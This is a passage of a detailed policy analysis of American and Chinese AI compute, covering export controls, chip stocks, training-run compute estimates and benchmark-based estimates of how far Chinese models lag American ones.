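Chinese government statistics are a better test. According to the consultancy Trivium China (2026), they put Inner Mongolia's AI compute at 277 exaflops (an exaflop is 10^18 operations per second), or about 17 percent of the national total, which implies a total of about 1,630 exaflops. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) gives an earlier official total of 788 exaflops for June 2025, measured at 16-bit precision. If the newer figure uses the same precision, it is equivalent to about 1.65 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's count of 1.8 million without rented chips. Officials do not list the chips they include, so the comparison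 is rough, but it makes it less likely that the domestic part of ChinaTalk's count is off by a factor of two or three.

### Satellite images and the Horinger data centre

Older comparisons between the two countries also came from adding up individual sites. In 2025 Pilz and colleagues published a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers, with roughly three-quarters of the listed capacity in the United States and 15 percent in China. Tao was still quoting similar shares that November. But the dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, and its coverage may have differed between countries. If it included a tenth of China's capacity and a fifth of America's, the true ratio of American to Chinese capacity would have been half the measured one. The dataset is now mainly of historical interest. In a 2026 note, Federal Reserve staff treat Epoch AI's later data on Chinese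 clusters as a lower bound.

Analysts can study individual sites using satellite images. They use the visible cooling equipment to estimate how much power a building can draw, and then work out how many chips that power could run. Permits and company statements are too unreliable to use alone, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

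Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies this method to a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. One building was running by June 2025, a second by May 2026 and a third by August 2026. The evidence included spinning fans, water vapour above cooling towers and parked cars. Epoch AI estimates that the site holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and has 170 megawatts of power for its computers. In its November 2026 study, Epoch AI put the site at 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world. That implies Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, nearly two-thirds of what ChinaTalk counted in all of China early that year.

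The images do not show which chips are in the buildings or how many racks are full. Epoch AI assumes that Horinger has Ascend 910B and 910C chips and that 76 percent of its rack space is occupied, which is the reported rate for the district. If every rack were full, the site would have about 9 percent of Colossus 2's capacity.

At least one Chinese site is larger than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another site in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, with 123,000 H100-equivalents, or about 11 percent of Colossus 2. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newest chips in the same region. These would add about 80,000 H100-equivalents. China could have larger sites that nobody outside the country has identified, but one ten times the size of the known sites would need well over a gigawatt of power, which is hard to hide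 from satellites.

### Why estimates of the gap run from fivefold to fiftyfold

Published ratios of American to Chinese compute differ mostly because they measure different things. The highest comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which counts only chips produced in 2026 and assumes that none are exported or smuggled to China. It puts the American lead at 21-fold if performance is measured with 8-bit numbers and 49-fold if it is measured with 4-bit numbers, which Blackwell chips process much faster.

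| Source | Period | What it compares | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues | 2025 | Capacity of known supercomputers, by location | About 5× |
| Epoch AI | 2022 to October 2026 | Chips that ended up in each country, including Chinese-made ones | About 7× |
| Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) | End of 2025 | Chips owned by five American companies and by all Chinese companies, without smuggled or rented chips | About 14× |
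| King | 2026, projected | Chips owned in each country | More than 20× |
| Institute for Progress | 2026 | New production only | 21–49× |
| Rhodium Group | 2027, projected | American installed compute and everything available to Chinese firms | 6–7×, or 12× with strict enforcement |

The best current estimate is probably that American developers could use about five times as much AI compute as Chinese developers. The United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022, or about 14 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers have access to 2.8 million, which gives a ratio of five, or between three and eight given the error range of ChinaTalk's estimate. This still slightly overstates American access, because some chips in the United States may serve Chinese customers.

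The gap in new chips is much larger than the gap in the existing stock, so the stock gap should widen unless imports or renting make up the difference. Epoch AI finds that the Chinese share of owned compute has already been falling.

The gap between the leading companies matters most for frontier models, but there is much less evidence about it. Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI puts OpenAI at about 1.7 million, and Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. No comparable public figures exist for ByteDance, Alibaba or DeepSeek. If one of them had a third of the Chinese total, its capacity would be a little over half of OpenAI's, while ten companies sharing the total equally would each have about a sixth of OpenAI's.

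According to figures from Del Sozzo and colleagues, a legal buyer needed about 24 permitted chips to match one of the best restricted chips before the H200 decision of January 2026, and about four after it. This ratio measures how much Chinese companies could gain from each import, but few imports followed the decision. Large sales would quickly increase China's computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million H200s would give China more compute than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029.

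### Did the controls build up China's own chip industry?

If the controls led China to make more chips than it otherwise would have, the number of chips lost through trade overstates the shortage. Huawei's production has grown, and Epoch AI expects the company to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice the 2025 figure. Before the controls, Nvidia had about 90 percent of China's high-end AI chip market. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) reports that Chinese designs are on track to take nearly 90 percent of that market this year, and that the restrictions have sped up the effort to build a domestic supply chain.

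Market share is a poor measure of supply, though, when both governments have kept out the main competitor. Huawei's 1.5 million chips provide about as much compute as 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of what Nvidia will ship in the same year. Huawei's newest model, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

Memory is currently the main limit on production. SemiAnalysis thinks SMIC can make enough processors for a large domestic market, using less than half of its advanced capacity. But an AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, and Chinese companies have only begun to make it in quantity. Epoch AI estimates where the memory for Huawei's 2026 chips will come from:

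- About 750,000 chips will use a slower kind of memory, which limits what they are good for.
- Another 510,000 will use foreign memory, either stockpiled or smuggled.
- Only about 240,000 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

The memory stockpile dates from before the December 2024 restriction on memory sales and should run out this year. A teardown of the Ascend 910C found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, so the chips of 2025 also depended on foreign parts. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028. Chip controls give Chinese manufacturers more customers, but controls on memory and equipment limit how many they can supply. The Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) estimates that Chinese processor manufacturing is three to five years behind TSMC and Chinese memory is three to four years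 behind the leaders.

Poor software makes Huawei's chips less useful. Developers describe CANN, Huawei's programming system, as unstable and poorly documented, according to Blablová and Rahman, whereas Nvidia's CUDA has been refined for more than fifteen years. ByteDance and Tencent have said they plan to use Huawei chips to run models and keep their Nvidia chips for training. DeepSeek also intends to use its 160,000 new chips only to run models, TechNode reports. This weakness may not last. Epoch AI points out that Chinese developers who have to use Ascend chips will find the faults and help Huawei fix them, which is how Nvidia's software improved.

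The objection could become stronger as Huawei's output grows. Under optimistic assumptions about memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be many times its present output, but less than a fifth of what Nvidia should produce in 2028.

The claim that the controls increased China's chip supply fails so far, even if we assume that no Chinese AI chip would exist without them. That assumption is certainly too strong, since Beijing named hardware as a weakness to correct in its 2017 AI plan. China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents in the country from all sources, or 9 percent of the world's total. The controls would have increased its supply only if Chinese companies with free access to Nvidia's products had bought less than that. AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that Chinese companies spend a quarter as much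 on chips as American ones, which at equal prices would have bought them around 16 percent of the world's total.

### How much compute the controls removed

Chinese companies paid almost $18 billion for H20s and received the equivalent of about 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. Two cases in its smuggling database imply a manufacturer's price of about $25,000 for an H100. At that price, the same money would have bought 720,000 H100s, if Nvidia could have supplied them. The extra 500,000 would have increased the compute inside China by more than a quarter. The companies might well have spent more, since smuggled chips sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which few buyers would pay if they could get enough chips legally.

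Chinese developers have therefore very likely had less compute for training than they would have had without the controls. All the plausible estimates of smuggling and domestic production fit that conclusion, and renting would reverse it only if Chinese developers rented far more compute than journalists have found. The size of the loss is much less certain. Several hundred thousand H100-equivalents is a reasonable minimum, but estimating a maximum would require knowing how many chips Chinese companies wanted and could have paid for.

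Chinese companies got good value from H20s for some of the work of running models. The $18 billion of H20s had about two and a half times the total memory bandwidth of the H100s that the same money would have bought.

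## Estimating the size of training runs

Chinese developers can use the equivalent of roughly 2.8 million H100s, but nobody can tell from that total how much computing went into any one model, because the same chips also serve users and run experiments. To judge whether Chinese training runs have fallen behind, researchers estimate the size of each run from what its developer has published about the model or hardware.

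### Two formulas, worked for DeepSeek-V3

One formula counts the operations that the model's design requires:

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

*C* is the run's total FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and *D* is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. To process a token, the model multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per weight. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

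Many large Chinese models use a design called mixture of experts, which divides the parameters into groups and uses only a few groups for each token. Only the parameters used for each token, called active parameters, count towards *N*. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is therefore 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

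The other formula starts from the hardware:

*C* = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that it achieves in practice. Chips fall short because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large runs.

DeepSeek reported 2.664 million H800-hours for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. An H800 can perform at most 9.89 × 10^14 16-bit floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, so at full speed the chips would have performed 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. At typical utilisation, the share of full speed that chips reach in practice, the run would have used 2.8 to 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The estimate from counting operations, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, is within that range and implies a utilisation of about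 35 percent.

This agreement makes it less likely that DeepSeek hid much of its computing. If the true number of chip-hours had been three times the reported one, utilisation would have been under 12 percent, which is hard to believe of a team that worked so hard to keep its chips busy. Outsiders can check the parameter count because DeepSeek published the weights, but they can't check the number of tokens. If DeepSeek had understated tokens and chip-hours by the same factor, the two formulas would still agree.

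Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because hardware estimates usually depend on a guess about utilisation. Hardware estimates also depend on which peak speed the researcher uses. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic for V3 with 8-bit numbers, which an H800 handles faster. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the H800's peak 8-bit speed at about 1.5 × 10^15 operations per second. Combining that speed with typical utilisation would have given an estimate of 4.4 to 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3, up to twice the correct figure.

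Developers also have to estimate the size of their own training runs. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on models made by training existing ones further, applies the hardware formula to determine whether its models fall under the European Union's AI Act. It uses a separate utilisation rate for each stage, one as high as 85 percent, and gets 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for the larger model. Assuming 30 percent for every stage would have given less than half that.

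### How little outsiders know about American runs

Both formulas require facts about the model or the hardware, and the leading American companies publish hardly any. Epoch AI therefore labels each estimate in its database with a confidence level. A "Confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the true value 90% of the time, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "Speculative" one within a factor of 31. The entries below come from a table Epoch AI compiled in December 2025.

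| Model | Country | Estimate (10^24 FLOP) | Label | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 3.4 | Confident | 1.1–10 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | 4.2 | Likely | 0.4–42 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | 15 | Speculative | 0.5–470 |
| GPT-5 | US | 66 | Speculative | 2–2,000 |
| Grok 3 | US | 350 | Likely | 35–3,500 |
| Grok 4 | US | 500 | Speculative | 16–16,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | US | none | Unknown | |
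| Gemini 3 Pro | US | none | Unknown | |

The ranges are cautious. Each label describes the least certain of three quantities (compute, parameters and data), so the compute estimate may be more certain than its label implies, and nobody thinks training Grok 4 took close to 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP. But Epoch AI has revised its estimates. In mid-2025 it estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3, about a third higher than its December figure, and 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4. By December it listed Claude Opus 4's compute as unknown.

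For some closed models, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then finds the compute that would normally produce the closed model's score. To check the method, Epoch AI hid the true figures for several models and estimated them this way. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put DeepSeek-V2, an unusually efficient model, at 4.6 times its real compute.

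That error matters here because the method assumes that developers are about equally efficient. Using such estimates to test whether Chinese developers need less compute than American ones would therefore assume part of the answer. Epoch AI also warns against using these estimates to study how benchmark scores depend on compute.

Another approach is to estimate a closed model's size from its factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tests models on facts of varying difficulty, on the theory that a larger model can store more of them. The method predicts 771 billion parameters for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion, and 14 billion for a Qwen model that has 8 billion. For the smallest models, it can be wrong by a factor of four. These errors are tolerable for a rough comparison, but the method estimates only total parameters, and calculating training compute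 requires the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens.

### Whether Chinese runs slowed after October 2022

The most direct comparison of growth rates comes from Epoch AI, which used its database as of January 7, 2025. Epoch took the ten largest models by training compute at each point in time, separately for China and the rest of the world, and kept only the language models, which left 49 Chinese models and 60 others. Since late 2021, training compute had grown 2.9-fold a year for the Chinese models and 4.8-fold a year for the others. At their own growth rate, Chinese developers would have needed about two years to reach the level the others had already reached, which implies that their largest training runs were about one-eighth the size.

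The controls don't explain when this difference began. Epoch AI found that a change of slope fits the Chinese data best in October 2021, a year before the first rules. A version of the analysis that also allowed a sudden jump put the change in April 2021 and growth since then at 3.5-fold a year. Extending the main trend lines backwards from the eightfold gap implies that the gap was already nearly threefold in October 2022.

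This is only a weak test of the controls. The analysis allowed at most one change of slope in each group. With that change placed in October 2021, a further slowdown in 2023 or 2024 could only have lowered the average growth rate for the whole period. Chinese companies could also buy H800s until November 2023, so losing those chips would have affected few of the models in a dataset that ends in January 2025. The result is evidence against a large, immediate effect of the October 2022 rules, but a later or smaller effect would fit it just as well as no effect.

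Newer models extend the comparison to the middle of 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Pretraining therefore took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three times as much as V3 roughly a year and a half earlier. Most of the increase came from training on more tokens. Headline sizes can be misleading because they usually count all the parameters, while training compute depends on the active ones. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company Z.ai with 744 billion parameters, more than twice as many as its predecessor, GLM-4.5. But the active parameters rose only from 32 billion to 40 billion, so the compute needed to train on each token rose by about a quarter.

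Kimi K3 is probably the largest Chinese training run of 2026 for which enough is known to guess the size. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports, from the files that Moonshot AI released, that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. The number of training tokens is unknown. If Moonshot used as many as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, the run took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A range of 15 trillion to 50 trillion tokens would give 0.9 to 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

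Runs of that size are not new in China. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 already included four Chinese models above 10^25 FLOP:

- GLM-4-Plus, from Z.ai (then called Zhipu), at 3.6 × 10^25
- ByteDance's Doubao-pro, at 2.5 × 10^25
- GLM-4, also from Zhipu, at 1.2 × 10^25
- Huawei's Pangu Ultra, at 1.1 × 10^25

On this evidence, the largest known Chinese runs have hardly grown, as we would expect if developers had run short of chips. Other readings are possible, however, because the figure for GLM-4-Plus comes from benchmark scores and may be several times too high, and companies that keep their token counts secret may have made larger runs that no one can document.

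American training runs are less well documented. A 2026 summary by Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 24 times the guess for Kimi K3. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times the guess for Kimi K3. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports a suspicion that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had made. At the illustrative growth rates used earlier, a threefold deficit corresponds to a lag of under six months and a 24-fold deficit to about 15 months, so the estimated lag depends largely on which American model is used.

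Estimates for the American models of 2026 are little more than guesswork. *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that Anthropic's Mythos 5 is about 14 times larger than Kimi K3 in active parameters, after adjusting for differences in design. The post assumed that Kimi K3 had 65 billion active parameters, but the released files show 104 billion.

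The size of a training run also depends on how many of the available chips a company uses and for how long. DeepSeek trained V3 in under two months on 2,048 H800s, less than 2 percent of the H800s that Chinese companies had bought. Running the same chips for another three and a half months would have tripled the training compute. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. But a company can extend a run only so far. At V3's utilisation, a run of Grok 4's estimated size would occupy about 186,000 H800s for three months, and Chinese companies bought only about 116,000. At that scale, the national supply of chips starts to matter, as does the number that one company can gather.

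### The computing that final-run estimates leave out

An estimate for a named model usually covers only the run that produced it. Before that run, developers test ideas at small scale, generate synthetic data (training text written by other models), and train models that fail or that they never release. After pretraining, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Formulas based on pretraining tokens omit this stage. DeepSeek built R1 by applying reinforcement learning to V3, and Epoch AI's December 2025 table lists R1 at 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, 6 × 10^23 more than V3. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then combined them into one model. The pretraining figure of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP excludes that work.

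Companies rarely disclose how much they spend on computing for research and development, but two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared this reported spending with the estimated cost of the final training runs for the models the two companies released. To convert FLOP to dollars, they assumed 15 to 35 percent utilisation for pretraining and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. They matched each spending period to models released a quarter later, because the spending comes before the release. The figures for OpenAI come from an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

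| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

Final runs were a small part of total spending at all three companies. The shares are rough, and MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models' final runs lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2 percent, which is a lower bound because the spending total still includes research on those models. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending.

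The totals matter more than the shares for assessing the export controls. OpenAI spent 15 times as much as MiniMax on final training runs, but 35 times as much on research and development compute overall. For Z.ai, the ratios are 18 and 23. Comparing only final runs therefore underestimates how far these companies are behind in compute, and a company that cuts experiments to protect its main run will seem to have more compute than it does.

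MiniMax's high share has two plausible explanations. Denain and Wu point out that a follower can learn from the leaders which methods work and skip many of the experiments. A company that can't get enough chips might also devote a larger share of them to its main run. Neither explanation fits Z.ai well, because its share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show whether either explanation is right.

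Better data exist for American companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute that five leading developers, none of them Chinese, use for research, training and serving users. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That figure, which includes the cost of serving customers, is about 28 times what MiniMax and Z.ai together spent on research compute in a year.

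### Why the "$6 million model" misled people

A table in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts the cost of V3's full training at $5.576 million, which is 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The report states that this excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. In early 2025 many people nonetheless took DeepSeek's success to mean that a company could build a leading model for about $6 million, and that a shortage of chips therefore hardly mattered.

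*Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), a comparison of the two companies' models, omits this qualification. It compares $5 million to $6 million for DeepSeek with about $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o and calls DeepSeek cost-efficient. If final runs made up the same share of DeepSeek's research computing as they did at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the research behind V3 cost between $25 million and $58 million in computing alone. Renting chips is also cheaper than owning them. At the manufacturer's price of $25,000 per H100, 2,048 chips would cost about $51 million before the servers and cables. V3's last stage of training took only 5,000 chip-hours partly because DeepSeek used the output of a separate reasoning model, and the $5 million to $6 million excludes that model's training.

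The final run was cheap, however. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list puts GPT-4o's training at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly 12 times V3's pretraining. At DeepSeek's cost per operation, that would come to about $62 million. The GPT-4o figure is estimated from benchmark scores, so the true ratio could be quite different, but V3 probably needed much less computing than its American rivals. The $6 million figure is not evidence that DeepSeek built V3 without many chips, or that it would not have done better with more.

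### Do developers stop just below legal thresholds?

The AI Act imposes extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which gives developers a reason to stay below that threshold. If many did, unusually many recorded runs would fall just under 10^25 FLOP and unusually few just over it. Economists call this pattern bunching and look for it in tax data, where incomes cluster just below the point where a higher rate begins. Bunching in training runs would suggest that threshold rules change what developers do, but it would not be evidence about the effect of chip controls.

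Nobody appears to have tested whether models cluster just below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 has 33 models above the threshold and 22 more that might be above it, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects future numbers, but neither tests for clustering. Developers showed no obvious rush to avoid the threshold in 2024, when they announced about two models a month above it, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, but the duties it triggers only began to apply in August 2025.

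DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining compute comes out 3 percent below the 10^25 threshold, but one model proves nothing, and its total training compute may be above the threshold. Thomson's developers counted every stage of training when they checked their models against the Act. Reinforcement learning and other later training added nearly a fifth to V3's compute to produce R1, and a much smaller addition would take V4-Pro over 10^25.

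Existing data make it difficult to test properly whether training runs cluster just below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Even a "Confident" estimate can be wrong by a factor of three, which would hide any such cluster. Researchers would have to use only models with published parameter and token counts, and compare how many fell just below and just above the threshold before and after August 2025. That would leave out most of the leading American models, although these are probably so far above the threshold that it no longer affects their size.

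## Benchmark gaps between American and Chinese models

The leading American companies keep the size of their training runs secret, but outsiders can test the finished models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Published comparisons from 2026 put the best Chinese models from a few weeks to about eight months behind the best American ones. Much of that variation comes from which tests researchers choose and how they convert scores into time.

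### How scores become months

Five more percentage points can mean a large advance on one benchmark and almost nothing on another. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, gets around this by estimating the ability of every test-taker and the difficulty of every question together. In its simplest form, the probability *p* that a model solves a task is:

*p* = σ(*θ* − *δ*)

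*θ* is the model's ability, *δ* is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are e^(*θ* − *δ*), so a given gain in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit a large table of results.

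The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. As scaling01 explains, it gives each benchmark a difficulty (the ability a model needs to score 50 percent) and a slope (how sharply scores rise with ability). Models can be compared even if they haven't all taken the same tests, because the calculation accounts for each test's difficulty. Two American models set the scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

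The simplest way to turn a score into a lag is to find when American models with about the same score came out. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's data. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored slightly less, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, scored slightly more, at 153.5. American developers therefore passed K2.6's level between five and eight and a half months before its release. Interpolating between the two American models gives a lag of about seven months.

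The alternative is to fit a trend line to each country's record scores and measure the time between the two lines reaching the same score. scaling01 prefers trend lines because they treat both countries alike and show whether the gap is growing, but concedes that they hide sudden changes.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's error range for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, a width equal to more than nine months of progress at the recent American pace of 14 points a year. The ranges for American models stretch upwards in the same way, so much of the error is probably shared and cancels out in a comparison. Even so, a difference of a month or two between two published lags is too small to mean much.

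### Epoch AI's lag since 2023

Since 2023, American developers have set every record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI. The lag has ranged from four to 14 months.

The closest thing to an update is *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026). It found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, compared with Epoch AI's earlier figures of three months and 7 points. It compares open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. But the gap is a rough guide to the national one, because the highest-scoring open models of early 2026 were Chinese, and K2.6 also outscored Alibaba's closed model, Qwen 3.6 Max Preview.

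Four months is a short lag for an 8-point gap. At 14 points a year, American developers need nearly seven months to gain 8 points, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which are also about 8 points apart, came out eight and a half months apart. The mismatch is probably because American scores rise in jumps. When a new American model far exceeds the previous record, the lag for any later follower that scores between the two is counted from the new model's release, even if the follower has barely passed the old record. This makes the lag look shorter than the gap in points implies, so the four-month figure is weak evidence that the lag has fallen from its earlier average of seven months.

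A lag measured in months also depends on how fast the leader is improving. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A follower 10 points behind would have been about 16 months behind at the old pace and about nine months behind at the new one. A shorter lag for Chinese models after 2024 therefore doesn't by itself mean that the controls were failing, because the lag could have shrunk even if the gap in ability stayed the same.

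### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

The US government tests Chinese models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, it found the model about as capable as GPT-5 and therefore about eight months behind. CAISI uses the one-parameter formula and rescales the result so that 400 points mean a tenfold change in the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, each plus or minus 28 points.

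The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. GPT-5.5 should solve 93 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, and about 60 percent of those that V4 Pro solves one time in ten. If the two errors are independent, the factor could be from 11 to 18.

A gap of that size matches about eight months of progress by the best American models. GPT-5, which performed about as well as V4 Pro, came out eight and a half months before GPT-5.5. On CAISI's scale, the best American models' odds of solving a given task were growing tenfold roughly every seven months.

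The single score also hides large differences between subjects:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another language | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 90% |
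| FrontierScience | Science olympiad and research problems | 79% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | School competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | 99% | 96% |
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |

V4 Pro was more than 30 percentage points behind on three benchmarks and within 7 points on the other six. Even on the hacking challenges, its overall odds of success were about a fifth of GPT-5.5's, rather than a fourteenth. Some of that discrepancy is normal, because every benchmark includes tasks that both models solve and tasks that neither does. But the one-parameter formula also assumes that a single ability explains performance on every benchmark. This describes V4 Pro poorly, since it nearly matches the leading model in school competition mathematics but is far behind it in hacking, and the eight-month figure is an average over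 subjects with very different lags.

An earlier evaluation, CAISI (2025), also found a larger gap in hacking than in mathematics. Kimi K2 Thinking, then the best Chinese model, scored 93 percent on one mathematics test, against 92 for GPT-5. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, it scored 40 percent, against 74 for GPT-5.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of about six months. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released little more than four months before GLM-5.2.

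The evidence that Chinese developers have gained two months on the Americans since April is thin. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about 2 points of each other on every software, science and mathematics test that both took. GLM-5.2 scored higher on the hacking challenges, 39 percent to V4 Pro's 32 percent, but slightly lower on PortBench. Part of the apparent gain may come from the change of tests, since CAISI reported no ARC-AGI-2 result for GLM-5.2, and V4 Pro had done badly on that test and two others.

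Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a clearer narrowing, but only in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro perform like closed models released four to seven months before them, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. The evaluation used 70 short tests of specific skills, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, a newsletter on AI research. The lag was longer in AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which requires a model to carry out many steps in sequence. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier, and V4 Pro did worse than one released seven months earlier.

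### Kimi K3, where the measures disagree

After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, published estimates of how far Chinese models lag American ones diverged more than before. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* acknowledges that the model's overall performance trails that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both released in the six weeks before the announcement.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | American models | Lag in months |
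|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 57 | Above Opus 4.8, below Fable 5 | 1.2–1.6 |
| Preliminary ECI estimate | 155.5 | Between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4–5.3 |
| ExploitBench (writing software exploits) | 32% | 76% for the leading models | Not published |
| The Last Ones (simulated network attack) | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 for the leading models | Not published |

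The top row uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) that combines nine evaluations. K3 ranked third in the world on this index, comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. To calculate the lag, scaling01 used the release dates of Opus 4.8, which was just below K3 and came out 49 days before it, and Fable 5, which was just above K3 and came out 37 days before it. On fitted trend lines, the lag was 2.9 months.

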